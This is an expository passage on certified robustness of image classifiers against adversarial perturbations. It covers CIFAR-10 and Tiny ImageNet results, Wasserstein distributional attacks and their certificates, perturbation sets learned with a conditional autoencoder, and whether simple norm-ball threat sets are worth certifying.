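The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 comes from SortNet, a specialised architecture whose output can't change by more than its input does. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods like this one are the undisputed leaders at that radius. All the other results come from the method Melis and colleagues propose, applied to a seven-layer convolutional network.

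The images are also small, at 32 by 32 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 64 by 64 for the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. Even so, Kaulen and colleagues ran complete verification of such networks on a cluster with four H100 GPUs per node.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues gave 60.5% as the best result. If that figure is for a radius of 2/255, the record has risen by less than five points since then.

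Much larger networks without certificates are more accurate under attack. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Nobody has proved that a better attack wouldn't lower the second figure.

### Budgets for a whole data distribution

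The 73.71% figure applies to an attacker who may change each image by up to eight brightness steps. When Le and colleagues instead allowed an average change of eight steps over all the images, the same network's accuracy fell to 32.90%. This attacker chooses a distribution from a Wasserstein ball around the data distribution.

In this ball, probability moves between whole images, rather than brightness between pixels. Any distance between images can be used, such as the l∞ distance in this attack, and the radius limits how far the probability moves on average.

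Suppose that changing the network's prediction takes a perturbation of size 0.5 on 40 of 100 images and size 3 on the other 60. An attacker limited to 0.4 on each image can't fool the network on any of them. An attacker limited to an average of 0.4 can divide a total of 40 among the images. Fooling the network on the first 40 images takes 20, and the remaining 20 is enough for six of the others.

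An attacker can concentrate its budget without making extreme changes. In the CIFAR-10 attack, accuracy fell by about 61 points, so the attacker used at most 13 brightness steps on average for each image it made the model misclassify.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* contains a certificate for this threat model. The classifier adds random noise to each image and classifies a single noisy copy. Let ψ(d) be an upper bound on how much the noise distributions around two images at distance d can differ. If the attacker moves an image by d, the chance of classifying it correctly changes by at most ψ(d).

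The bound ψ has to be concave, which means that it rises more and more slowly as d grows. Its average over unequal changes then never exceeds its value at the average change. If the average change is at most ε, the accuracy over the whole distribution therefore falls by at most ψ(ε), however the attacker divides the budget. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and l2 changes,

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2·σ)),

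where erf is the error function from statistics. With σ = 0.5 and an average change of 0.25, the accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 percentage points.

The certificate covers only average accuracy, not individual predictions. But computing it takes only about 25 seconds for a CIFAR-10 distribution with 100,000 samples, and it can cover natural changes that alter pixel values greatly. For example, a classifier that uses one randomly chosen colour channel has a certified accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. This is presumably because the shift only multiplies the channel by a constant, and rescaling the channel's brightest value to 1 removes that constant.

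Le and colleagues instead bound the average training loss. They prove that it can't exceed the loss on the unaltered data plus Lε, where L limits how fast the loss can rise as an image changes. For a ReLU network, they obtain L from the steepest slope over all possible on-off patterns of its ReLUs.

A bound on the loss also limits the error rate. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. If the average loss is provably at most 0.2, the network misclassifies at most 29% of the images.

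The word "tight" in the title applies only under a special condition, which the paper illustrates with a network that has two inputs and eight hidden units. Searching all the ReLU patterns of a large network would be impractical. For a transformer with H layers and input size n, the paper's bound on L grows like n^(H/2), which is a factor of 10^12 for 12 layers and n = 100. A guarantee with a constant that large would almost certainly be vacuous. The paper's results for large networks, including the 32.90%, come from attacks, not certificates.

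### Learning a threat set from examples

Every certificate described so far requires a mathematical description of what may change. Nobody has a formula for all the photographs that look the same to a person, all the ways snow can cover a road sign, or all the prompts that might lead a chatbot to give harmful help. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit perceptual changes, and leave weather and facial expressions to future work.

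*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proposes learning the threat set from data. The method needs pairs of images, such as a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. A generative model called a conditional variational autoencoder learns to compress the difference into a short list of numbers, the code, and to rebuild the changed image from the clear one and the code. If g(x, z) is the image that the model generates from a clear image x and a code z, the learned threat set is

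all images g(x, z) for which the length of z is at most ε.

The attacker now chooses a point in a norm ball of codes instead of images. In tests on common image corruptions of CIFAR-10, networks trained for l2 and l∞ robustness reached about 90% accuracy in the easiest ordinary test. Against the worst codes, accuracy was at most 58.4% with l2 training and 60.2% with l∞ training, and it fell to 20.6% and 23.6% in the hardest setting.

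A verifier could treat the generator and the classifier as one long network and start IBP from a box of codes. But the generator is a deep network and can't be merged into the classifier's first layer like the flow matrix for Wasserstein attacks, so the intervals would already be loose by the time they reached the image.

Randomised smoothing over codes would avoid these bounds, but to take the vote the defender has to add noise to the attacker's code, and a deployed system receives only the changed image. The defender can't generally get the same effect by changing the image again because, as with rotations, two changes in a row usually aren't equivalent to one.

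A proof covers only what the generator can produce. If all the training pairs show light fog, a certificate for the learned set doesn't extend to heavy fog or snow. The generator may also produce images that no weather would cause. The guarantee remains valid, but these extra images can make the network harder to certify for no practical benefit.

A code of ten numbers can describe at most a ten-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A real foggy photograph will almost never lie exactly on this surface, so strictly speaking the certificate covers almost no real photographs. A verifier could add a small norm ball around every generated image to cover the generator's errors, but this would require a bound on the size of those errors. The paper doesn't provide one, because it evaluates its learned sets by averages over test images, which don't limit the worst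 case.

For harmful prompts, the data are a more serious problem. A generator trained on known attacks would produce variations of them, while attackers look for new ones.

### Whether simple threat sets are worth certifying

Real attackers don't keep to simple threat sets. Wong and colleagues mention printed glasses that fool face recognition and graffiti that fools traffic-sign classifiers, neither of which stays within a small norm ball. Hu and colleagues consider training on randomly distorted images an effective defence against narrow sets of distortions, such as rotations, so these may not need a proof.

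Training a network so that its robustness can be certified can also make it less accurate and, judging by AutoAttack, the best available test, less robust. Melis and colleagues compare each of their certified networks with the adversarially trained network that served as its teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network's accuracy was 53.69% on unaltered images, against the teacher's 73.55%, and 36.69% under AutoAttack, against 41.99%.

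The main reply is that such tests have been wrong before, as with the Wasserstein defence of 2019, and a valid certificate rules out that kind of error. Small pixel changes also belong to almost every realistic threat set, so a network that fails on them is vulnerable under the larger set too. Hu and colleagues add that defending against a broad set such as a Wasserstein ball is harder, but doesn't require the defender to know which distortion will occur.

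Verifiers also build complicated sets from simple ones. They represent a Wasserstein ball as an l1 ball of flows, a patch attack as a collection of boxes, and a learned set as a ball of latent codes. Better methods for norm balls therefore help with other threats, even if no real attack stays within a norm ball.

Simple threat sets are a good subject for research, but a user needs a set that matches the actual attacker more closely. A limit on the size of a sticker describes something physical, and a system can enforce a length limit by rejecting files or texts that exceed it. A limit of eight brightness steps per pixel rarely reflects a real constraint, because an attacker who can change a pixel by eight steps can usually change it by nine.
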